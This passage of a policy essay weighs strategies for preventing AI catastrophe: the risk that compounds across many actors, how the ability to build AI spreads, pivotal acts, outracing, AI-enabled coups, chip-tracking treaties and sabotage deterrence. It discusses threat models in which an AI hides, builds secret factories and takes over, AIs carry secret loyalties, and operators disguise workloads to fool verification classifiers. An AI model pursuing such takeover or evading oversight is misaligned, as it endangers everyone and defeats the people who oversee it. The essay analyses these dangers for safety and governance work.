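The same commenter thinks the biggest obstacle to strict regulation is doubt about how likely misalignment is, so research that demonstrates the danger may be the best way to get it passed. Barten replies that people readily believe an AI could be misaligned but have trouble believing it could soon be powerful enough to take over. That was a reasonable reading of public opinion in 2023. AI's power is much harder to doubt now, so evidence about its aims probably matters more.

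Some methods of making an AI safe would make it a poor guardian against other AIs. The blogger dynomight, in *The second system problem*, imagines a guardian AI built to stop dangerous ones. If its makers keep it safe by limiting its intelligence, an unlimited AI will outsmart it. If it can only follow orders, it will lose to an AI that acts on its own initiative. If it is shut off from the world, it can't stop another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes. A guardian therefore needs broad powers and an alignment method that works without such restrictions. Even then, any remaining alignment tax would put it at a disadvantage. An aligned research assistant would be a great success for a laboratory but might be of little use as a guardian.

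### How the risk adds up

If nothing stops further attempts, the steady risk that worried Katzke and Bullock grows with the number of actors as well as with time. Let *p* be the chance that one actor causes a catastrophe in one year, *n* the number of actors and *t* the number of years. If every chance is independent and stays the same, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

A single actor with a 1% yearly risk has about a 39% chance of causing a catastrophe within fifty years. Twenty such actors have about an 18% chance of causing one in a single year and are almost certain to cause one within fifty years.

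The result depends on each of these assumptions. If all twenty actors use the same alignment method, and that method has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, they will all fail or all succeed, and the risk in the first year is 1%, not 18%. If the method has no flaw, later years add no further risk from that source. Widespread adoption of one good method therefore reduces risk more than the formula suggests, though a bad method would make every actor fail at once. The formula also counts any single failure as a catastrophe, so it overstates the risk if aligned AIs can contain some failures.

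The assumption of constant risk matters most over long periods. If one actor's yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the total risk over fifty years is about 9.5%, and it barely rises after that. If the yearly risk instead rises by a twentieth every year, the total over fifty years is about 88%. A success story therefore has to keep the yearly risk falling, though it doesn't have to eliminate it at once. Better alignment methods and stronger defences would lower the risk, while the spread of AI capability raises it because more people become able to make the fatal mistake.

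### How the ability to build AI spreads

AI capability spreads partly because training gets cheaper. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Other estimates vary nearly as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of roughly a factor of three or four a year. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the factor might be 60, based on how quickly other models match a given benchmark score with less computing power. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60 was too high but agreed that three was too low for developers who are catching up.

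Chips are getting cheaper as well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in their performance per dollar at 49% a year. If a training run costs $1 billion today, and the computing it needs falls by a factor of *g* each year, then matching the result in five years will cost

$1 billion ÷ (*g* × 1.49)^5

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost after five years |
|---|---|
| 2 times | $4.3 million |
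| 3 times | $560,000 |
| 10 times | $1,400 |

At 50 times a year, the run would cost 44 cents after five years, which is a good reason not to trust the higher rates for that long. The calculation also leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a small company or a criminal gang could afford the run.

If training cost $1,400, the situation would come close to a case that dynomight borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from some glass, some metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks today's society could not survive such a discovery, and that preventing disaster would require surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Regulating a few companies with enormous data centres is a much more modest task, so the cost of training largely determines how intrusive regulation has to be.

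A developer can save even more by distilling somebody else's model, which means training a smaller model to imitate its outputs. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities but took only 3% as much computing to train. If a company sells access to an aligned AI, a rival could therefore use that AI's outputs to train an unaligned one.

Published research spreads capability too, and a few ideas may matter far more than the rest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2025 paper that attributes most of the apparent progress in pretraining algorithms to a handful of inventions whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One of them is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. If progress depends on so few ideas, then once those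 ideas are public, companies can't contain much of it by keeping hundreds of small improvements secret.

Someone who steals a trained model doesn't have to train one. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends strong security around model weights so that reckless actors can't steal and deploy them. It also proposes limiting the release of the most powerful models' weights and malicious actors' access to large computing clusters. These measures have to work together, because restricting access to clusters doesn't stop someone who steals a trained model, and preventing theft doesn't help if the weights are publicly released.

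Open-weight models are the easiest to get. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the closed frontier by an average of only four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an earlier figure, from October 2025, of about three months. In hacking, Epoch AI's latest estimate of the lag is six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, compared with six to ten months for models it had tested earlier.

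These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But even if the gap stayed at ten months, a freely downloadable model would be capable of takeover less than a year after the first closed one. It might soon be cheap to run, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

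Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

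Cheaper training also helps the leaders. In the slowest case in the table, a leader still spending $1 billion on a run in five years would have about 235 times as much computing as a newcomer spending $4.3 million. Leaders are also spending more each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some inventions also help big spenders most. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run, but 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

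Whether this is reassuring depends on what makes an AI capable of takeover. If an AI needs only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to design a pathogen that nobody can stop, newcomers will reach that level however far ahead the leaders are. If it has to overpower the AIs that already exist, the leaders' growing advantage may keep everyone else below the threshold. The second possibility is more hopeful, but it requires the leaders to use some of their advantage to protect other people.

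### Aligned AIs with different owners

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd worries that the spread of AI capability could be fatal even if every AI were aligned with its owner. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because the people in charge of AI projects like power. If progress is fairly gradual, the first AGI will not be able to disable the world's chips all at once. It would have to sabotage rival projects by breaking into their software and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the AGI's owners might not dare to try.

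More and more people would then control AIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later, one of them might order an AI to hide, build hidden factories, develop new weapons and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once by a growing number of people. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but each person has reason to attack before somebody else does, and the first attacker probably wins.

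A commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first to attack wins, the first responsible owner could also win and then prevent all later attacks. If such a protective strike is too hard, an aggressive one should be too. Herd agreed that both take the same capabilities but feared that the worst owner would use them first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction and someone with selfish plans for the future may not. After the discussion, Herd added that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a protective strike before AGI spread, even if that was risky.

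The objection is a good one, but a protective strike is harder than an aggressive one. It has to stop every rival without killing great numbers of people, and whoever launches it then has to keep new rivals from appearing. An aggressor can accept far more damage. So there may be a period when only a ruthless attacker could win, and that period would be especially dangerous if AI capability spread widely during it.

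Other commenters were less convinced that attacking is worthwhile. One doubted that offence has such a large advantage in most fields, though biotechnology may be an exception. Another noted that every owner would have superhuman advice, and that a well-designed AI would warn its owner if an order was likely to end in disaster. A warning would help with owners who had misjudged their own interests, but not with those who understood the danger to others and didn't care.

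### The polarity problem

Herd's scenario suggests that fewer AIs would be safer. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively reach the opposite conclusion. They study how likely it is that one superintelligence, rather than several, will shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. To explain why it matters, they imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the survivor is aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people will have powerful allies. Humanity might then gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries often do.

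This is hard to reconcile with Barten's worry that one unaligned AI may be enough. The table compares the chance of a good outcome with one AI and with twenty, if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | One AI | Twenty AIs, if one aligned AI can protect people | Twenty AIs, if one unaligned AI can destroy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% | almost 0% |
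| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | almost 100% | 82% |

If a few aligned AIs can protect everyone, having many is a sensible precaution against a poor alignment method. If a single unaligned AI can destroy everyone, each additional AI adds danger, even when the method is very good. Neither extreme is very likely, but which one is closer to the truth matters more than the number of AIs. If twenty AIs all used the same method, and it worked either for all of them or for none, having twenty would be no different from having one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AIs on balance, but they acknowledge that several superintelligences might fight a long war with humans as the civilian casualties. A high enough risk of lasting conflict would reverse their preference.

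Their model of how a single AI comes to dominate also helps with the question of who could strike first. The leading AI wins if it can attack before the next one has a defence:

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the leader is 30 days ahead, an attack takes 20 days to prepare, and a defence takes 5. The leader will be ready to attack on day 20, but its rival will not have a defence until day 35, so the leader can win. If an attack took 40 days to prepare, the rival would be safe.

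The lag works against an aggressor that starts late. With the same 30-day gap and 20-day attack, it could not strike until day 50, 45 days after the leader had completed its defence. On these numbers, an attacker needs a lead of more than 15 days, so Herd's worst owner could win only with that lead over everyone else. In the model, however, a completed defence is permanent. Herd expects a hidden AI to keep inventing attacks until one works, in which case the leader would have to keep improving its defences for as long as anyone else could build a rival.

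## Stopping rivals through one powerful AI or project

A leader could avoid that endless defence by preventing anyone else from building a rival. It could do this with one forceful act, or by getting so far ahead that later AIs no longer threaten it.

### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a pivotal act as a very large task, done with an aligned AGI, that prevents other people from building an unaligned one. The standard example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. The wiki page *Pivotal act* quotes an earlier version from a dialogue between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, in which the AI would build self-replicating machines "and use them (only) to melt all GPUs". Yudkowsky uses the example to test whether a proposed alignment method could align an AI able to do something that big, and isn't proposing to carry it out. The example mildly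 overestimates the power a real act would take.

Some people use the term for any action that decisively improves humanity's chances. For example, an AI might scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. In one month, each copy would have more than 800 years to think. This would destroy nobody's property, but the copies would still have to solve alignment, and someone would still have to deal with the rivals.

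Yudkowsky argues that there is little time to stop rivals, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. If the large developers all held back, smaller ones would eventually get there, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Using AI to improve public debate wouldn't stop the next laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first aligned AGI has to stop that laboratory, and that a weak AI couldn't. If a weak AI were enough, people could already do the job themselves, but they can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. The builders therefore need an AI that is capable of killing everyone but doesn't want to.

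Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that could stop rivals if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current techniques are not on course to meet even that low standard of safety.

The first premise has held up well. American frontier developers are a few months apart and open-weight models are less than a year behind, so two years now looks generous. The premise that persuasion is too slow has held up less well, because the American government did not act slowly when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. However, that dispute was about misuse, and stopping one company falls far short of stopping everyone.

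Christiano shares much of the pessimism about governments. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that the response to COVID lowered his already modest confidence that humanity would rise to a new challenge. But he still thought strict controls on powerful computers were more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was. A political effort should be judged this way, against the odds of the alternative. Suppose there is a 20% chance of aligning a strong enough AI before a rival builds an unaligned one, a 50% chance that the pivotal act then works, and an 80% chance that the AI's owners use their power well afterwards. The whole plan then has an 8% chance of success, so a political effort with a 10% chance would be better. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless therefore has the least reason to rely on a pivotal act. At least one long-standing defender of such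 acts has come to prefer international agreements for roughly this reason.

### Is there an act that is strong enough and safe to attempt?

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who opposes such plans, lists four methods in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). An AGI could hack competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run a mass media campaign to get them shut down legally, or make threats and bargain. The robots would stop rivals most completely, but they require the most dangerous AI. Hacking requires a less dangerous AI, but rivals would keep their staff and any offline copies of their data. A media campaign is slower and might not affect a foreign government's project. None of the four is clearly both sufficient and safe, as Yudkowsky would expect.

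The AI also couldn't practise burning all GPUs because, as Yudkowsky points out, people would notice the first failed attempt. Its good behaviour would have to carry over from safe training to an act unlike anything it had done before. Christiano expects early powerful AIs to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects. That would make the jump smaller, but the AI would still be attacking the world's computers for the first time.

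A gradual rise in AI capability would also make it harder for one project to stop its rivals. Christiano thinks that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs will either have transformed human research or have killed people in more mundane ways. If he is right, no project will ever have an overwhelmingly powerful AI while the rest of the world is still much as it is today. Its owners would have to rely on hacking and surveillance, which Herd fears could start a nuclear war. In the comments on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd adds that owners may put off an act that would kill people until it would kill even more.

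A gradual rise seems less certain than it once did. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, usually defined as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. When progress is faster, the same lead produces a larger gap in capability. At METR's measured rate, a four-month lead means that the leader's AI can complete tasks a little over twice as long as those its rival's AI can complete. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every month, the leader's AI could complete tasks sixteen times as long. The leader might then briefly have the means for a decisive act, but it would have had almost no time to check the AI that would carry it out.

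Melting every GPU once wouldn't be enough, because factories could make more. Suppose nobody replaces the chips, and would-be builders are left with a thousandth of the computing power they need. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of ten a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, they will have enough after three years. If it falls by a factor of three a year, they will have enough after a little over six. Research would probably slow down without chips for experiments, so the delay would probably be longer, but it would still be temporary. To keep stopping rivals, the owner would have to watch chip factories and data centres for as long as anyone could rebuild them.

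The winners may not use the time well, either. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* considers a favourable case in which a project has already produced smarter humans and a limited AI then removes the outside competition. Pressure from inside the project could still leave too little time to work out what aims a superintelligence should have. In a similar failure in the three-pillar model, the American government shuts down every competing project as it appears, and its own developers hold back for years. Public pressure grows, and after a decade of delays the head of the laboratory deploys an AGI that kills everyone, having claimed to be pretty sure that it wouldn't.

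### What planning such an act does to the race

Critch accepts that AGI is dangerous and that another project will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets the others continue, but doesn't think this justifies the first developer in using its AGI to attack them. Before it has AGI, that developer will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone.

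Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The project has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions become reluctant to work with it, and its own staff begin to suspect each other of disloyalty. Once the project has a powerful technology, it faces pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors who learn of the plan, perhaps from former employees, have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they take more risks to develop the technology first.

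An EA Forum post, *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, describes a game between two equally capable developers. The status quo is worth 0 to each, a catastrophe is worth −1, and the first to build friendly AI immediately controls all other AI development. Suppose, for example, that racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whether one or both developers race, that winning is worth 0.5, and that living under the other's control is worth −0.5.

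A developer that races alone expects 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it has reason to start. Its rival expects −0.6 if it stays out and −0.2 if it joins, since each then has an even chance of winning. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose instead that winning brings no control over the loser and is worth only 0.2. A developer that races alone then expects −0.04, so neither has reason to start. The threat of a pivotal act makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening, which supports Critch's objection. But winning a race to AGI might bring enormous power even if nobody had planned a pivotal act, so renouncing the act wouldn't necessarily end the race.

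Critch thinks humanity should be able to shut down a runaway AI quickly, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics. But Critch objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan and hold that capability.

### Pivotal processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many actors bring about the change in stages. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts. Critch doesn't promise that the process would succeed, but considers it safer and more practical than a pivotal act because it doesn't change the whole world at once or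 alarm everybody.

Yudkowsky asks in reply who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He argues that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs mainly because it is vaguer. This is a fair criticism of the example, since a global system that can destroy anyone's computers gives whoever controls it a great deal of power, even if a committee builds it.

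An engineer and another reader discussed in the same comments how hard the detection would be. An imprecise detector would either shut down innocent computers or miss rogue AIs, depending on how readily it fires. A precise detector would need updates to keep up with the newest AIs, but updating it would give attackers more ways in, including through the people who write the updates. The engineer thought that careful design, with isolated machines, encrypted alerts and human review, could solve much of the hacking problem, but doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour. Even if nobody hacked it, a system that checked ten million computers a day and wrongly flagged one in a million would select ten innocent targets every day.

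A comment defending pivotal acts welcomes processes as an option but objects to ruling out acts in advance. The commenter expects cautious projects to be much slower than reckless ones, so every extra committee or approval makes it more likely that a reckless project finishes first. A plan that causes no harm itself can still fail to prevent a disaster. The commenter also fears that if people treat the subject as shameful, someone will make a last-minute attempt at an act that hasn't been through years of open criticism.

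This is a good argument for discussing pivotal acts in public, but a weaker argument for letting a company prepare one. Outsiders can work through scenarios and probabilities without building the capability, and a company already preparing to attack its rivals has strong reasons to keep its plans secret.

### Reducing the risk without a decisive act

Christiano rejects the search for a single decisive act. He argues that aligned AIs can reduce the risk gradually, as well as postpone the critical try, by helping with research, demonstrating danger and making a takeover harder. No one contribution has to be decisive. Making a takeover harder includes using up what Christiano calls "free energy", the untaken opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. If unaligned AI poses a 10% risk each year, and better research cuts that by a third, demonstrations by a fifth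 and the loss of free energy by half, the annual risk falls to about 2.7%.

Defenders of pivotal acts can reply that a risk of 2.7% a year is still far too high, since over thirty years it would add up to 56%. Christiano's approach therefore has to keep reducing the risk, either indefinitely or until there is some lasting arrangement. But it doesn't require anyone to have an AI that could overpower the world, and a failure in one place doesn't ruin everything else.

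Another reader of Critch's second post objects that the idea of a pivotal act excludes this kind of progress, such as a process that would probably get another fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. The disagreement depends largely on whether the future changes through many small shifts or a few large, sudden ones. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if the danger comes from the single most reckless developer, because small shifts work well on the average developer but less well in that case.

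### Outracing

A leader might also win without attacking anybody. A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested that a safe leading project could use its research and market advantages to grow faster than others. It could then protect people with vaccines and similar defences, deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tries to harm many people, and help others make deals. As a major limitation, the same reader later noted that safety takes time and money, so a less cautious project might overtake the leader.

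How much safety the leader can afford depends on how far it still has to go. Suppose that it is four months ahead and needs another 24 months' worth of progress before no rival could threaten it. The rival will reach that point in 28 months. If safety work adds a quarter to the time each advance takes, the leader will need 30 months and lose. To win, it must keep

alignment tax < lead ÷ distance still to go

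which here is 4 ÷ 24, or about 17%. With a one-month lead, the limit is about 4%. If the leader's better AIs made its research 10% faster than its rival's, the limit for a four-month lead would rise to about 28%. Customers and governments that prefer a cautious developer could raise it further by sending money or computing its way. Theft and distillation lower it, because they let the rival skip work that the leader had to do.

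Outracing thus works best when the alignment tax is small, which is also when rivals may be willing to adopt the method themselves. When the tax is high, the leader most needs some way of dealing with rivals, but outracing is the first option to fail. It also fails, however fast the leader moves, if a lagging AI can still do irreparable damage by designing a pathogen. States that expect to lose may also try to sabotage the leader before they are left behind.

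### Who holds the power afterwards

Christiano notes that a laboratory with the hard power to stop rivals by restricting computers could also dictate a new world order, and that states would be right to see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates both how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

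AI could nevertheless make seizing power easier. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that AI systems could replace those people. They identify three main dangers: AIs loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into AIs, and exclusive access by a few people to capabilities useful in a coup.

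A project preparing a pivotal act comes close to requiring the first and third of these. Its AI must obey a small group in an attack on everyone else's property, and nobody outside the group can have an AI able to resist. The natural safeguards against a coup would also hinder the project. An AI trained to refuse to help anyone seize power might refuse to burn the world's GPUs, and if its developers made an exception for emergencies, the people giving the orders would probably also be the ones declaring them. Sharing access among several institutions would protect against a coup but make a quick, secret act almost impossible.

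A human takeover might also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power, and can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI handed power back to them, that would be some evidence that it was aligned with them. But they would have taken the risk before they had that evidence, and exposed everyone else to it without their consent.

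The best argument for accepting concentrated power is that the alternative could be worse. If advanced AI can build cheap weapons against which no defence works, everyone who has such an AI can threaten everyone else. The only protection may be for a few governments to develop it first and keep the dangerous capabilities to themselves, while letting the public use AI for medicine and other ordinary purposes. Ordinary people might even live very well, because a few rulers with enough wealth could support everybody at little cost to themselves, and would need to care only slightly about other people's welfare to do so.

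This argument requires attacks to be cheap or easy to conceal, as well as easier than defence. Eli Tyre, whose analysis Herd quotes in a footnote, thinks conflict between powerful AIs would tend towards such weapons, because attackers can choose the ones that are hardest to stop. Even if attacks are like this, the argument supports a monopoly on certain dangerous capabilities, not rule by whichever company is ahead. People who depended on their rulers' kindness would have no remedy if those rulers changed their minds or had worse successors. A permanent monopoly under a bad government would also fail Katzke and Bullock's test, which requires an endgame to keep humanity's options open. People who want rights that will survive such a monopoly need to secure them before it exists.

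A small group of powers might act together, so that each could at least object to what the others did. Herd hopes that the first people to control AGI will see the danger, share the benefits, and declare a worldwide moratorium on further development, which their AIs would enforce with as little force as possible. They would need far less force if most governments had already agreed to the moratorium.

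## Stopping unsafe development by international agreement

Each government that agreed to such a moratorium would want proof that the others were keeping to it. The United States and China don't trust each other enough to rely on promises, so an agreement has to restrict something that inspectors can find and count.

### Why agreements focus on chips

An AI developer needs algorithms, data, skilled people and computing power. Algorithms can be emailed, and researchers can carry the ideas behind them across borders. But frontier training also takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier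 AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Governments that controlled any one of these steps could stop most production of new frontier chips.

Chip sales also leave records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a small share, but more than enough for a large secret project.

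### Checking compliance, step by step

Verification starts with each government declaring the AI chips in its country. It orders the chips' owners to report them, compares the reports with manufacturers' sales records, and gives the other parties a list. Foreign inspectors can then check a sample of the records. New chips are easier to account for than old ones, because inspectors can follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today and don't expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

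Inspectors then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install tamper-proof cameras. Similar work is fairly routine at nuclear facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals there, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

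Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, since a data centre that answers customers' questions today could train a new model tomorrow. With current methods, chips have to exchange data much faster for training than for running a finished model, so inspectors can connect them with slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors can also measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that operators might disguise a forbidden workload so that an automated classifier accepts it.

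In the long run, chips could report how people use them and shut down if anyone tampered with them. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a capable state. Until then, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips. If they still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off, which is crude but already possible.

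Monitoring how existing models are used is harder than preventing the training of new ones. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, it wasn't obvious that existing AIs could contribute much to building superintelligence. Since then, teams of Claude agents have outperformed experienced researchers on measurable alignment problems, and similar agents could look for cheaper ways to train a dangerous model. An agreement signed now would therefore have to cover some uses of existing models. Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid this because it requires more invasive controls.

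The last step is to search for undeclared chips. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of different sizes with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long each site would take to perform 10^24 operations, the most their draft allows for a training run. The unit is Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

| Capacity in H100s | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
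|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A 10-megawatt load, with cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days |
| 16 | Two servers | 2 years |

In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below that size. A site with 1,000 chips could therefore go undetected and break the draft's limit in under two weeks. But the limit is deliberately low, and breaking it once would not necessarily produce a dangerous AI. A site with 10,000 chips is more worrying because it could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, roughly 300 times the limit.

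These figures also apply only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think someone could hide a site with 10,000 chips, and they can't rule out one with 100,000, though hiding it would be difficult. Investigators would probably need a whistleblower or a spy to find such a site. Yet the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed focus mostly on monitoring known facilities, which is the easier problem.

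### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, shows how an agreement built on these methods might look. The United States and China would lead a coalition that all other states could join. No country could safely stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

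New training above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Some existing models required more than that, including R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained with about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computing, and because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

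A good deal of alignment research could continue under these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Training even a trillion-parameter model on Anthropic's three million tokens of ethical advice would take only about 2 × 10^19 operations, one five-hundredth of the level at which monitoring begins.

Owners would have 120 days to move any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared and monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. States outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, giving those states a reason to join.

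The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues regret but think unavoidable. States would ban or monitor research on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. To check compliance, they would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could plausibly keep track of many of them. A few people pursuing a completely different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

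If a state broke the rules, others could impose sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could sabotage or seize the chips, or bomb the data centre. The member would not need permission first, but the coalition's Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

The council is also the draft's weakest point. It would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to approve any inspection of a suspected secret site. Each could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to choose between accepting the refusal, imposing sanctions and attacking, at a time when it had reason to fear a serious violation. The draft would be safer if neither country could veto an inspection of itself, though that might make both less willing to sign.

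Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe one possible path on which the two powers begin with joint declarations and early tracking of chips, then set up secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs. Next they negotiate limits and test the verification methods before the full agreement takes effect. The world would use the time to solve alignment and related problems before building superintelligence. Going slowly makes the final agreement harder to enforce, because algorithms improve and chips spread while governments prepare for it.

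Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under an agreement the world would give up benefits from more capable AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They add that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they consider the present course worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable for a democracy with working courts, but less reassuring for people whose government would use the new powers without that check.

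### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that great powers would keep to a moratorium. Armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would justify stopping, and without verification each side would assume that the other was cheating. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause but a weaker one to the MIRI draft, which includes inspections and the threat of force.

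Hendrycks and colleagues propose to deter states from racing to build superintelligence by relying on a threat of sabotage that they think already exists. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that races ahead may lose control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and use the AI to dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

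A rival would begin with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, or bomb the site. Further escalation would mean wider conflict. Defending a large data centre against all of this would be extremely difficult. Building it underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and the rival could sabotage it during construction.

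To keep the standoff stable, states would tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build their data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify these sites. They could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that verify which data centres are only serving customers, so that nobody attacks those.

The other two parts of the strategy are non-proliferation and competition. States would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Sellers would need licences, and chips could report their location and stop working if moved to a forbidden country. States would compete by using AI in their economies and armed forces and by making more of their own chips. American factories would reduce the danger that a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply, but making chips in more countries conflicts with verification, because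 inspectors would have to monitor every country that can make frontier chips.

### Where deterrence could fail

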